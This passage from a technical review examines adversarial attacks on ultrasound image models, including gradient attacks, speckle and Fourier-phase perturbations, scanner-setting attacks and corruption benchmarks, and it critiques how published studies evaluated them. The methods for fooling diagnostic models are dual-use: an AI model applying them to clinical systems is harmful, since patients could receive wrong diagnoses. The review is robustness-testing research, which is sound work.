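A Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies a stripe pattern with k cycles across a 256-pixel image by

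exp(−2π² · σ² · (k/256)²)

The denoiser's blur has a σ of 1 and passes 99% of the amplitude at 5 cycles, 65% at 38 cycles and 4% at 102 cycles. It barely weakens the lower part of the band that the Fourier-phase attack uses, but removes most of the upper end. It doesn't change Fourier phase, so every pattern that survives keeps the wrong phase the attack gave it. The median filter that follows is harder to analyse, but its 3-by-3 window is too small to affect broad patterns much.

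So far this supports the explanation. But the denoiser also passes most of the speckle attack's noise, because the attack has already smoothed that noise with a wider filter. In evenly bright tissue, the surviving share of the noise amplitude is

√(1.5² / (1.5² + 1²)) = 0.83

For independent pixel noise it would be only 0.28. The speckle attack's noise is thus not the fine grain that a light blur removes.

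For the Fourier-phase attack, the share of noise that survives the blur depends on the frequency band. The estimates here assume that the band has sharp edges and that the image's magnitudes fall in inverse proportion to frequency, as they roughly do in photographs. About 63% of the noise amplitude survives in a band from 21.5 to 70 cycles, the midpoints of the permitted limits. The share is 91% in the lowest permitted band, from 5 to 38 cycles, and 37% in the highest, from 38 to 102. Dietrich and McShannon do not report which bands the attacker used. Unless those were mostly low, the blur removed more of the Fourier-phase noise than of the speckle noise, while their explanation depends on the opposite.

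Alternatively, the defences may have disrupted the attacker's selection. The attacker kept whichever of 500 versions did most harm to one exact image, and part of that harm came from how the noise happened to line up with the image and the model's decision threshold. Any small change, such as a blur, shift or slight enlargement, would disturb some of that chance alignment. This would fit the similar recoveries, from 28% to 36%, that three quite different defences achieved against the speckle attack. It might also explain the smaller gains against the Fourier-phase attack, if the 500 versions of that attack differed less in their effect.

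The luck explanation is untested, but a tester could easily check it by applying the denoiser to versions that the attacker had not selected. If the explanation is right, denoising should help much less on those versions. A second check would be to shift an attacked image by one pixel, then shift the resulting mask back.

Defences against fine noise have also failed against smoother perturbations in photographs. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018), a black-box attack made of broad patterns got past JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of colour levels without using any knowledge of either defence. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found that leading defences for ImageNet classifiers were about as vulnerable to such patterns as undefended models. So even if later experiments confirm that the Fourier-phase attack is harder to filter, the problem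 would not be peculiar to ultrasound.

### An attacker who queries the defended model

Dietrich and McShannon created the attacked images once, using the undefended model, and then passed them through each defence. They justify this by imagining a hospital that installs a defence without the attacker knowing.

That scenario fits poorly with the paper's description of the attacker, who sends images to a service and studies the masks that come back. If the service denoises its inputs, the returned masks already include the effect of denoising. The attacker would then search for noise that survives the defence, even without knowing that the defence exists. The tested scenario fits only an attacker who had collected the attacked images before the hospital installed the defence.

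*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) states that anyone proposing a defence must attempt an adaptive attack on it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose defences. The recoveries of 28% to 36% are therefore probably optimistic. An adaptive test would have taken little computation here. Repeating the speckle attack against the denoised model takes 500 queries for each of 31 images, or 15,500 predictions by a small network. A defence that averages five copies would require 77,500.

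### "Modality-specific" or "attack-specific"?

The abstract of the February preprint says the results highlight "modality-specific challenges", meaning challenges particular to one type of imaging, here ultrasound. The journal version's abstract says "attack-specific challenges" instead. The preprint's conclusion likewise describes a "modality-specific asymmetry in defensibility", while the journal version's refers to an attack-dependent difference under the conditions of the study.

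The revision also softened several other claims. The preprint says that none of the defences mitigated the Fourier-phase attack, while the journal version says that the study did not demonstrate a significant recovery. The preprint describes an attacker who maintains "visual imperceptibility". The journal version instead refers to high visual similarity and states that no radiologist or sonographer judged whether the changes were visible. The preprint suggests that black-box access alone may be enough to cause clinically meaningful failures, but the journal version describes the experiment as a stress test in which the attack used the true outline.

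The new wording is closer to the evidence. A claim about ultrasound as a modality needs a comparison with another modality, which the study does not include. The study tested one model on one dataset from one centre, so it cannot show that the results hold even for thyroid images from a different scanner. There is good evidence that the damage was "attack-specific", since two attacks with similar L2 norms lowered Dice by very different amounts. The term is still too strong for the defences, because the data are compatible with the defences recovering the same proportion of the loss from each attack.

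The journal version keeps one claim about modality. Its discussion of SimBA contrasts generic perturbations with "modality-specific strategies", based on an attack that changed about 34 pixels per image.

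## Do attacks designed for photographs work on ultrasound models?

SimBA barely affected the thyroid model, but it is a weak attack. Stronger, gradient-based attacks developed for photographs seriously degrade the performance of ultrasound models. It is less clear whether these attacks are enough to test an ultrasound model's robustness.

Researchers use the word "transfer" for three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

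- An attack method transfers if the same search procedure works on a new kind of image.
- An adversarial image transfers if it was made to fool one model and also fools another.
- Robustness transfers if a model that withstands one type of perturbation also withstands a different type. Kang, Sun and colleagues studied this in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), which Dietrich and McShannon cite when they discuss why their defences helped more against one attack than the other.

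### Gradient attacks on ultrasound

In *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a segmentation network to resist attacks and compared it with seven others. One of their datasets, TN-SCUI, contains 3,644 ultrasound images of thyroid nodules. They kept about 730 of these for testing, compared with 31 in the thyroid study. They attacked each network with PGD, once under an L-infinity bound and once under an L2 bound. The table shows the Dice coefficients of a plain U-Net on ultrasound and on two other types of scan.

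| Images | No attack | PGD, L-infinity | PGD, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid ultrasound | 0.830 | 0.376 | 0.635 |
| Lung CT | 0.867 | 0.376 | 0.769 |
| Liver MRI | 0.764 | 0.218 | 0.641 |

The L-infinity PGD attack lowered the eight networks' Dice scores on the ultrasound images by between 0.24 and 0.58, without using any information about speckle or beamforming.

The exact numbers are less reliable. Lu and colleagues call their step size and budget "standard" but give no values, so readers can't tell whether the attack stayed within 8/255. The rows are also hard to compare. Brightness runs from 0 to 1 in the ultrasound and CT images, but the MRI scans use a scale based on their standard deviation, so the same numerical budget would allow a different amount of change. The paper also contains errors. Its text describes the CT results as ultrasound results, and it gives one network an average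 Dice and an average IoU of exactly 0.396 on attacked CT images, which is only possible if every image scores either 0 or 1. The identical 0.376 for ultrasound and CT is probably not another error, because the corresponding IoU scores differ. The large drop is probably real, since a similar U-Net fell from 0.861 to 0.406 in a separate experiment on the thyroid images.

In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, Budathoki and Dhakal (2025) attacked a model that takes a text prompt along with the image, after adapting it to heart ultrasound. With 40 PGD steps and an L-infinity limit of 0.03 (about 8/255), Dice fell from 0.90 to 0.34. A limit of 0.01 lowered it to 0.47. The smaller limit is less than three grey levels, or 0.6 dB on a 60 dB display, which is about a ninth of the standard deviation of fully developed speckle.

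Breast ultrasound models are vulnerable too. Ahmed, Loja and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Segmentation Methods Against Adversarial Attacks in Breast Ultrasound*, tested five segmentation models against five gradient attacks:

- FGSM takes one full-size step along the sign of the gradient.
- BIM takes several smaller steps, starting from the original image.
- PGD and PGD-L2 search within an L-infinity and an L2 bound respectively.
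- Jitter is an iterative attack with a different loss.

The convolutional networks UResNet and DeepLabV3 kept more of their accuracy than TransUNet, SAM and Efficient SAM, which use transformers. Convolutional networks use small local filters, while transformers can relate distant parts of an image directly. Ahmed and colleagues measured IoU for the tumour, for the background and as an average of the two. The average can be well above zero even when a model misses the whole tumour. If a tumour fills 5% of an image and an attack erases the whole mask, tumour IoU is 0 and background IoU is 0.95, so the average is 0.475.

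Even attacks on very few pixels sometimes work on ultrasound. *One Pixel Can Change the Diagnosis* (Huang, Sahel and colleagues, 2025) tested a breast ultrasound classifier in two ways. The One Pixel Attack, which searches for one pixel to change and a new value for it, made the model misclassify 17 test images it had originally classified correctly. Setting a single pixel to black, to imitate device noise, did the same for 29. The One Pixel Attack can also choose black, so a perfect search would have fooled the model on at least 29 images. The attack missed at least 12 of them, so a black-box search can greatly understate a model's weakness.

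These results don't carry over directly to segmentation. Even before the attack, the classifier had lower confidence on the images where the attack succeeded, so many were probably borderline cases. Changing one pixel can switch a borderline diagnosis from benign to malignant, but a segmentation model whose output is borderline at a few pixels may change its mask only at those pixels.

A rough calculation shows why PGD can succeed where SimBA fails. For small changes, the loss rises by approximately the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change multiplied by its gradient. Suppose that every gradient has the same size and that both attacks always move pixels in the harmful direction. PGD can change all 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 image by 8/255, while SimBA in the thyroid study changed about 34 pixels by 0.05. The ratio of the two effects is

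(65,536 × 8/255) / (34 × 0.05) ≈ 1,200

Real gradients vary and the loss does not keep rising linearly, so the actual ratio could be very different. But the calculation shows that SimBA's failure is poor evidence about whether gradient attacks work.

### Are medical models more fragile than models for photographs?

Budathoki and Dhakal cite a 2021 paper by Ma and colleagues for the claim that networks for medical images are more vulnerable to attack than networks for ordinary photographs. Their own results for ultrasound seem consistent with this. They ran the same attacks on heart ultrasound, colour endoscopy images and colour skin photographs, and found the largest losses on heart ultrasound. The table shows Dice at a limit of 0.03.

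| Images | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart ultrasound | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Endoscopy | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Skin photographs | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Under FGSM, the endoscopy model lost more than the ultrasound model, although ultrasound looks exceptionally fragile in the PGD column. PGD was evidently not working properly on the colour images. It is essentially FGSM repeated in small steps, so a well-tuned PGD attack should do at least as much damage, but it did less on both sets of colour images. On endoscopy images, PGD even did more harm at a limit of 0.01 (Dice 0.71) than at 0.03, although the larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does.

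With the stronger of the two attacks on each dataset, the losses are 0.56 for ultrasound, 0.21 for endoscopy and 0.12 for skin photographs. Ultrasound still has the largest loss, but a properly tuned PGD might narrow or close the gap.

Budathoki and Dhakal suggest that colour images are safer because an attack would have to disrupt all three colour channels at once, which they consider unlikely. However, both of their attacks change every channel of every pixel at each step. They also describe the model as taking three channels for every input. If they copied the grey ultrasound image into all three and let the attack change each copy separately, the attacked image could contain colours that no greyscale file can store. This extra freedom for the attacker on ultrasound might explain some of the difference.

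In an earlier comparison of medical classifiers, the ranking was different, and speckled images were harder to attack than photographs. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) tested universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a model on most images. It used skin photographs, chest X-rays and optical coherence tomography (OCT) images, which are cross-sections of the retina made with light and contain speckle, as ultrasound images do. Under an L-infinity bound, which limits the change to any one pixel, the pattern changed the model's answer on 90% of skin photographs but only 74% of OCT images, even though the limit was larger for OCT (about 15 grey levels, against 9.5).

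That comparison is also confounded. The skin model sorted images into seven classes and the OCT model into four, and the skin model was less accurate to begin with (88% against 96%). More classes and less certain predictions both make it easier to change a result. Similar differences affect any comparison between medical and photographic models, as do differences in the amount of training data, the image size and the share of the image that the target fills. The existing evidence shows that medical models can be very fragile, but not that the medical content of the images is the reason.

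Hirano and colleagues also tested random patterns of the same size as the adversarial ones, a control that the thyroid study lacks. Under the L-infinity bound, the random patterns changed the same model's prediction on only 12% of skin photographs and 3% of OCT images. Most of the adversarial patterns' effect therefore came from the specific pattern rather than its size.

### Do adversarial images fool other models?

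An attacker who cannot inspect or query a hospital's model could train a similar model, alter images to fool it, and hope that they also fool the hospital's model. A tester without access to a vendor's model might do the same.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (Malik, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on six networks that segment three-dimensional CT and MRI scans. The study included no ultrasound. It compared attacks on pixel values, including PGD with a budget of 8/255, with a frequency-based attack called VAFA. VAFA splits a scan into blocks, converts each block into frequency components and rounds them more coarsely, much as JPEG compression does. It searches for the rounding that most harms the segmentation.

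The table shows the average drop in Dice score when Malik and colleagues used a U-Net to make the altered scans. "Others" means the five networks the attack did not use.

| Scans | PGD, U-Net itself | PGD, others | VAFA, U-Net itself | VAFA, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT (BTCV) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Abdominal organs, CT (AbdomenCT-1k) | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
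| Heart, MRI (ACDC) | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Head and neck tumours, CT/PET (Hecktor) | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

On the first set of abdominal scans, random noise lowered the other networks' Dice scores by about 0.007, and PGD images made with the U-Net lowered them only slightly more. Malik and colleagues attribute this weak transfer to overfitting, because after many steps the perturbation becomes too specific to one network. FGSM takes only one step, and its images transferred somewhat better.

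A vendor should not treat a network's resistance to adversarial images made for another network as evidence of robustness. SegResNet lost only 0.01 Dice on PGD images made for the U-Net, but 0.61 when Malik and colleagues ran PGD on SegResNet directly.

VAFA's large advantage should be interpreted cautiously because its budget limits how much it rounds frequency components, not how much it changes pixel values. The two attacks may therefore have changed the scans by very different amounts, as SimBA and the speckle attack did in the thyroid study. Malik and colleagues report that, except on the heart scans, VAFA's scans generally resembled the originals more closely according to LPIPS, a similarity score based on a neural network's internal features. This makes it less likely that VAFA's advantage came simply from making more visible changes.

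The advantage also mostly disappeared on the Hecktor scans. When Malik and colleagues used SegResNet to make the altered scans, PGD lowered the other networks' Dice scores by 0.14, while VAFA lowered them by only 0.07. Hecktor was the only tumour dataset of the four, so it is the closest to thyroid nodule segmentation. We can't tell from one dataset whether segmenting tumours was the reason, but the result makes it risky to assume that frequency-based attacks would transfer better between ultrasound models.

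Rankings of network types by robustness do not carry over either. Malik and colleagues found transformers more robust than convolutional networks on average, while Ahmed and colleagues found the opposite for breast ultrasound. The studies used different networks, training and attacks, so a tester cannot choose a robust ultrasound model by its architecture alone.

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that has to work across different images. Budathoki and Dhakal looked for one that would fool their segmentation model but found none. They may have missed one, since Hirano and colleagues easily found such patterns for classifiers.

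### Does protection against one perturbation help against another?

The usual way to make a model robust is adversarial training, which means training it on attacked images. Lu and colleagues tested this only on CT. It raised the U-Net's Dice from 0.376 to 0.763 under the L-infinity attack, and from 0.769 to 0.837 under the L2 attack. The training procedure they describe uses sign-based steps, as L-infinity PGD does. If they used this procedure for both results, training against L-infinity attacks also gave some protection against L2 attacks.

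Their own network did even better after adversarial training, with a Dice score of 0.871 under the L-infinity attack, compared with 0.873 on clean images without adversarial training. When an attack barely lowers the Dice score, the network may be extremely robust, or PGD may have failed to find the harmful changes. A stronger attack, such as the segmentation ensemble SEA, would help show which is true.

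The network's design also illustrates why protection against PGD may not extend to speckle-like noise. Before segmentation, the network splits the image into a coarse version and three bands of fine detail (horizontal, vertical and diagonal). Lu and colleagues consider the diagonal band especially sensitive to noise such as speckle, so the network discards it from one copy of the image and combines the result with features from the unfiltered image.

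For a 2-by-2 block of pixels a, b, c and d, the diagonal detail is (a − b − c + d)/2. Independent pixel noise has a quarter of its power in this band. If speckle has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring pixels, and the correlation falls with distance along a Gaussian curve, 0.25% of its power is in the band. Discarding the band would remove almost none of that speckle, but would remove more if resizing had made the speckle nearly independent from pixel to pixel.

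The wavelet step contributed little even against PGD. On the thyroid images, the complete design raised Dice under the L-infinity attack from 0.406 to 0.654. Adding noise inside the network during training accounted for 0.126 of the gain, a module that combines detail at several scales for 0.096, and the wavelet step for 0.026.

Adversarial training does not always protect a model, even against the type of attack used in training. Hirano and colleagues retrained their classifiers on images with universal perturbations and then searched for new perturbations. Robustness improved in very few cases. Dietrich and McShannon suggest training ultrasound models on speckle-like and Fourier-phase perturbations, but did not test this. A useful experiment would be to train a model on each type and test whether it resists the other, and whether either model does better than one trained with ordinary PGD.

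### Is a strong generic attack enough?

Someone could argue that ultrasound needs no attacks of its own. An L-infinity bound permits every change in which no pixel moves by more than ε, whatever pattern those changes form. It therefore includes every speckle-like change of that size, as well as every blur, band or shadow. If S is the set of speckle-like changes, then

min Dice over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε  ≤  min Dice over all δ in S with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

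Speckle-like changes are a subset of all the changes within the bound, so if a complete search finds no change that lowers Dice below 0.70, no speckle-like change within the bound can do so either. A special speckle attack would then add no information, and it could be badly designed.

The logic is correct, but no real attack tries every possible change, so a model that passes might still fail on a speckle-like change that PGD missed.

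The inequality also helps only when a model passes. If PGD lowers Dice to 0.38, the tester learns that some change within the bound is harmful, but not whether any realistic change is. Two models could both score 0.38 under PGD while one scores 0.80 under speckle-like noise and the other 0.50. The ultrasound models tested so far have mostly failed badly under strong gradient attacks, so testers will usually face this problem.

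The bound also excludes some changes that matter. In the thyroid study, the speckle attack had an L-infinity norm of 0.27 and the Fourier-phase attack 0.09, so a model could pass a perfect test at 8/255 (0.031) and still fail under both. Other attacks don't use a pixel bound. *Prompt2Perturb* (Medghalchi, 2025) alters breast ultrasound images by adjusting the encoded text prompt that guides a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in steps. Medghalchi reports that the resulting images look more natural and fool models more effectively than those from existing attacks.

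Raising the L-infinity limit to 0.27 would cover a typical speckle attack but make the test meaningless. Every pixel could then change by 69 grey levels, so an attacker could brighten a nodule and darken its surroundings by that amount, erasing a difference of up to 32 dB on a 60 dB display. If the nodule is no longer visible, a model that marks nothing has not made a mistake.

An L2 bound is a better candidate. The speckle attack's average L2 norm was 5.9, so a gradient search with an L2 budget of 5.9 would include speckle perturbations of average size. That budget is smaller than the 8.0 that an ordinary L-infinity PGD attack reaches if it changes every pixel of a 256 × 256 image by 8/255.

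But even this budget lets an attacker remove some nodules. If a nodule fills 5% of the image, or 3,277 pixels, the attacker can brighten all of it by

5.9 / √3,277 ≈ 0.10

An attack that changes pixels by 26 grey levels, or about 6 dB on a 60 dB display, can hide a nodule whose echoes are half as strong as those of the surrounding tissue. A low Dice score could then mean either that the attack fooled the model or that it removed the nodule from the image.

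Testers can keep the gradient search but limit it to speckle-like noise, excluding other patterns of the same size. The attacker in the thyroid study drew this noise at random. A tester with access to the model's gradients could instead calculate how each noise value affects the loss and adjust all the values together, while keeping the noise's grain, strength and position within chosen limits. This would search for harmful noise far more thoroughly than random draws.

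## Which disturbances can a scanner produce, and do existing tests include them?

Speckle-like noise, gain adjustments, shadows from bone and a new machine's filters can all change an ultrasound image without anyone editing the file. Researchers have made ultrasound classifiers give wrong results by changing only the settings used to turn echoes into images. But corruption tests for medical images mostly cover brightness, contrast, blur and noise, and leave out shadows, uneven brightness with depth, and changes of probe.

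### Where each disturbance enters

The table lists the main disturbances roughly in the order they enter the imaging chain. The entries in the last column are inferred from how scanners form images, not from experiments.

| Disturbance | Where it enters | Effect on the image | Can a tester imitate it on a stored image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe frequency | Transmitted pulse | Changes sharpness, grain size and penetration | Partly: detail is easy to remove but not to add |
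| Probe angle, position and pressure | Contact with the patient | Changes the anatomy in view, the strength of edges and the speckle | No: this needs a second scan |
| Shadowing | Path of the sound | Darkens a band behind bone, gas or calcium | Roughly |
| Haze | Path of the sound | Stray echoes brighten dark areas | Roughly |
| Phase aberration | Path of the sound | Blurs edges and coarsens the grain | No: this needs the signals from each element |
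| Movement | Between pulses or frames | Blurs or skews structures | Roughly |
| Depth setting | Acquisition | Changes the size of the anatomy in pixels | Only by zooming in |
| Gain | Amplification | Shifts all grey levels equally | Yes, apart from clipped pixels |
| Attenuation compensation | Amplification that varies with depth | Brightens or darkens deep tissue | Yes, if the tester knows each pixel's depth |
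| Dynamic range and grey map | Log compression | Changes contrast | Nearly, apart from clipped pixels |
| Vendor filtering | Mostly after compression | Smooths speckle and may sharpen edges | A tester can add a filter but not remove the vendor's |

Testers cannot always simulate a change in scanner settings from a stored image, and depth is one example. If an operator increases the depth from 4 cm to 6 cm, a nodule's width on the screen shrinks by a third and its area by 56%. A tester can imitate a decrease in depth by cropping and enlarging the image, but cannot imitate this increase because the file contains no data from below 4 cm.

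Haze affects dark areas far more than bright ones because stray echoes add to the real ones before log compression. Suppose a stray echo is 30 dB weaker than the brightest echo in the image. It would raise the level of tissue at −10 dB by at most 0.8 dB, or about 4 grey levels on a 60 dB display, but would raise a cyst at −60 dB by about 30 dB, or 129 grey levels. A tester who imitates haze by adding the same grey value everywhere would brighten the tissue far too much relative to the cyst.

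Some disturbances occur together. A higher probe frequency weakens deep echoes, and an operator who sees a dark image will usually turn up the gain or the attenuation compensation. A test that changes one setting at a time may therefore include images that no operator would have saved.

### Attacks that only change image-processing settings

Byra and colleagues limited their attack on a fatty-liver classifier to three settings. They had the raw echo signals (RF data) from 33 patients, so they could rebuild each image instead of editing its pixels.

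| Setting | Starting value | Permitted range | Change per round | Value in a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuation coefficient, dB/(cm·MHz) | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Lower threshold (black), dB | 10 | 5 to 15 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| Upper threshold (white), dB | 55 | 50 to 60 | 0.5 | 54.5 |

In each round, the attack estimates which way to change each setting to raise the classifier's loss, then moves the setting one step that way. It stops when the diagnosis changes or the settings reach their limits. The classifier diagnosed 27 of the 33 patients correctly, and the attack changed 13 of those diagnoses (48%). With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 31% to 66%.

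The successful example in the table could have taken only three rounds, if the upper threshold fell twice and rose once. Each round needs six loss values, so the search would have used about 20 queries, compared with 500 in the thyroid study. But the search had more informative feedback, because the loss reveals the classifier's confidence.

The new settings look close to the old ones, but their effect on the pixels is large. A higher attenuation coefficient makes the software amplify deep echoes more. If the correction covers the sound's round trip, the extra amplification at a depth of 10 cm is

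2 × 10 × 2.5 × (1.05 − 0.9) = 7.5 dB

Take an echo from that depth that measured 30 dB with the original settings. Assuming that the decibel scale keeps the same reference, its grey level changes as follows:

- Before: 255 × (30 − 10) / (55 − 10) = 113
- After: 255 × (37.5 − 11.5) / (54.5 − 11.5) = 154

The pixel becomes 41 levels brighter, about five times the common attack budget of eight levels (8/255). A 30 dB echo right next to the probe becomes 4 levels darker. The attack therefore adds a smooth brightness gradient from top to bottom, which a pixel test with that budget would exclude.

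The permitted range extends well beyond this example. At 10 cm, an attenuation coefficient of 0.5 would weaken the echo by 20 dB and turn the same pixel black if the lower threshold stayed at 10 dB. An operator would probably notice and correct that. Byra and colleagues chose the range to keep perturbations "relatively small", but they did not derive it from settings that clinics use. Some of the 13 successes may therefore depend on images that no operator would accept.

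The choice of disease also makes the result harder to interpret. A fatty liver usually looks brighter than the neighbouring kidney and weakens deeper echoes. Changing the attenuation compensation alters these signs, so the classifier's output may sometimes have been reasonable for a misleading image. Its training images from this scanner also used only one combination of settings, and training on more varied settings might make it more robust.

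On the other hand, the count of 13 may be too low, because the search followed a single path from the starting values. With the same step sizes, there are only 17 × 21 × 21 = 7,497 combinations. Trying all of them on 27 images would take about 202,000 predictions, which is practical for most networks. A tester could then report the worst result on the whole grid, which isn't possible for pixel changes because there are too many patterns to try.

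An earlier experiment changed only the dynamic range. Byra, Sznajder and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Ultrasound Image Reconstruction Method on Breast Lesion Classification*, trained three classifiers on breast mass images with a dynamic range of 50 dB. They then rebuilt each test image with ranges between 45 and 55 dB, which they describe as typical in practice, and kept the version that gave the worst result. No pixel changed by more than about 26 grey levels, but the classifiers' AUCs fell from 0.86, 0.83 and 0.86 to 0.59, 0.58 and 0.69. AUC is the probability that a malignant mass gets a higher score than a benign one, and guessing would give 0.5.

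These limits are more realistic, but the drop in AUC still exaggerates the clinical risk. The attacker knew each diagnosis and could use 45 dB for one patient and 55 dB for the next. When Byra and colleagues chose the most helpful setting for each patient, AUC rose to between 0.96 and 0.97. A department that changed its presets would apply one value to everyone. If this raised all the malignancy scores by a similar amount, the order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same.

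### Searching with an image generator

Medghalchi, Heidari and colleagues, in *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)*, tried to keep their attack realistic by passing images through Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public image generator. The attack works like this:

1. Compress a breast ultrasound image into the generator's internal code and add a little random noise.
2. Let the generator remove the noise, guided by an encoded text prompt that describes an ultrasound image of a breast tumour.
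3. Convert the code back into an image and give it to the classifier.
4. Adjust the encoding of the prompt to increase the classifier's error, while keeping the generator's estimate of the noise accurate.
5. Repeat this 500 times and keep the version closest to the original.

The generator stays unchanged. The table shows how often the attack fooled three classifiers on images from three breast datasets. The figures in brackets are for Diff-PGD, an existing attack that combines PGD with a diffusion model.

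| Dataset | DenseNet121 | ResNet34 | SqueezeNet1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUSI | 98% (100%) | 97% (100%) | 96% (74%) |
| BUS-BRA | 94% (100%) | 93% (100%) | 74% (75%) |
| UDIAT | 86% (100%) | 97% (100%) | 76% (77%) |

Diff-PGD had a higher success rate than the new attack by Medghalchi and colleagues in eight of the nine comparisons, although they describe their images as more effective than those from existing attacks. The new attack did better mainly on two measures of visual similarity and realism.

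Ordinary PGD succeeded on only 16% to 57% of images, even with 200 steps, while single-step FGSM succeeded on 49% to 98%. FGSM was allowed larger perturbations (0.05 against 0.03), but such a weak result from PGD suggests that it was poorly tuned.

A generator trained mostly on photographs is not guaranteed to produce a valid ultrasound image. The results resemble ultrasound largely because the attack starts from a real scan and uses only the first 50 of the generator's 1,000 noise levels. The generator stores each block of 8 by 8 pixels as roughly four numbers. Speckle varies within such a block, so much of the grain in the redrawn image comes from the generator rather than the scan. The attack does not require this new grain to have the right spread or to widen with depth, nor does it require a shadow to continue to the bottom of the image.

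Medghalchi and colleagues argue that low noise levels mainly affect fine detail, which also depends on the probe's frequency and angle. That is true, but a change in fine detail is not necessarily one that a different probe would produce. Their evidence for realism is similarity scores and example images, not radiologists' judgements.

A tester could measure the speckle statistics before and after the attack to see whether they stayed plausible. The tester could also pass images through the generator without attacking the classifier. If many diagnoses still changed, redrawing the image would explain part of the attack's success.

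### Adapting these attacks to segmentation

An attack on a classifier can stop once the diagnosis changes, but a segmentation mask can get gradually worse, so testers should use the attack's full budget and report the lowest Dice coefficient found.

Attacks that change scanner settings are easy to adapt to segmentation: the tester replaces the classifier's loss with Dice and tries every combination of settings. The anatomy does not move, so the reference mask normally stays valid, but some settings can erase the edge. If a nodule returns echoes at 8 dB and the surrounding tissue at 12 dB, setting the lower threshold to 5 dB keeps the difference visible, while setting it to 15 dB turns both black. The tester should exclude settings at which a human reader cannot find the outline.

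Such a test needs RF data with outlines. The breast dataset that Byra and colleagues used contains RF signals from 231 masses, and a radiologist marked the region of each mass. Part of the dataset is freely available, so a tester could start with that part after checking that the marked regions are precise enough to serve as reference masks.

A generator is harder to use because it can move a nodule's edge. If it makes the nodule two pixels wider, a model that draws a wider outline is correct, but comparing that outline with the original mask would show an error. The tester would have to keep the generator from moving the edge or ask radiologists to outline the nodules in the altered images.

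### What corruption tests include

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) adapted the ImageNet-C benchmark to 12 collections of medical images, including one of breast ultrasound. *RobustMedSAM* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested segmentation models on six types of medical image. *US-JEPA* (Radhachandran, Ivezić and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers built on general-purpose ultrasound networks. The table shows which disturbances each team applied to ultrasound.

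| Disturbance | Di Salvo and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Radhachandran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contrast | Reduced only | Yes | Reduced only |
| Blur | Motion | Gaussian | Gaussian |
| Speckle noise | Yes | Yes | Yes, with correlated pixels |
| Other noise | No | Gaussian, salt-and-pepper | No |
| JPEG compression, pixelation | Yes | No | No |
| Shadows, haze, brightness that varies with depth | No | No | No |
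| Vendor filtering, probe angle | No | No | No |

Di Salvo and colleagues found that corruption lowered average balanced accuracy across their 12 collections from 75.4% to 56.2% for ResNet50 and from 78.9% to 72.0% for a transformer. Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight. The averages also cover X-rays, microscope images and skin photographs, so they are weak evidence about ultrasound.

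The test by Li and colleagues is more relevant because it measures segmentation, but its ultrasound corruptions barely affected the standard model, SAM. SAM outlines whatever object the user marks, in this case with three points inside the true mask. Its Dice coefficient on breast ultrasound was 0.717 for clean images and 0.718 for corrupted ones. On abdominal ultrasound, it fell from 0.477 to 0.463. The scores for individual corruptions appear to come from the same two datasets. If so, speckle noise lowered Dice by only about 0.003 and salt-and-pepper noise by about 0.015.

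SAM may be robust to this noise, the noise may be too weak, or the three points may make the task easy. Li and colleagues do not give their noise formulas or severities, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns isolated pixels black or white, is also a strange choice for testing ultrasound models, because it looks more like file corruption than a scanner fault.

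On breast ultrasound, the model that Li and colleagues propose had a higher Dice on corrupted images (0.760) than on clean ones (0.610), probably because they used only corrupted images to train it to draw masks. It beat SAM on the corrupted breast images but did much worse than SAM on the clean ones. Li and colleagues report that the two models are about equally accurate on clean images, which is true of the average over six datasets but not of breast ultrasound.

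Radhachandran and colleagues use a better noise pattern, made by smoothing random noise so that neighbouring pixels are correlated, as they are in speckle. But they multiply the finished image by this pattern, which makes the noise too strong in bright tissue relative to dark tissue.

Their three severity levels may also differ less than intended. The standard deviation of the noise before smoothing rises from 0.35 to 0.70 to 1.05, but the smoothing window also grows. If the smoothing were a plain average over 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels, the standard deviations after smoothing would be 0.12, 0.14 and 0.15, and the levels would differ mostly in grain size. Rescaling the noise after smoothing, as Dietrich and McShannon did, avoids this problem.

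Blur caused some of the largest losses. On lung ultrasound, the strongest blur reduced the F1 score of an existing network called URFM from 92.1 to 41.8, while the scores of the two new networks fell to 69.5 and 78.4. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100 here.

However, Gaussian blur is a poor model of an unfocused beam. A wider beam produces coarser speckle with about the same contrast, while blurring a finished image smooths the speckle away. URFM may have failed because the blur removed the speckle, which an unfocused beam would not do.

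The contrast test reduces each pixel's distance from the median brightness to 70%, 50% or 30%. On a display that covers 60 dB, this is like widening the dynamic range to 86, 120 or 200 dB. Reversing the Mayo Clinic's change of presets would reduce contrast to about 79%, so even the test's mildest level reduces contrast more than that.

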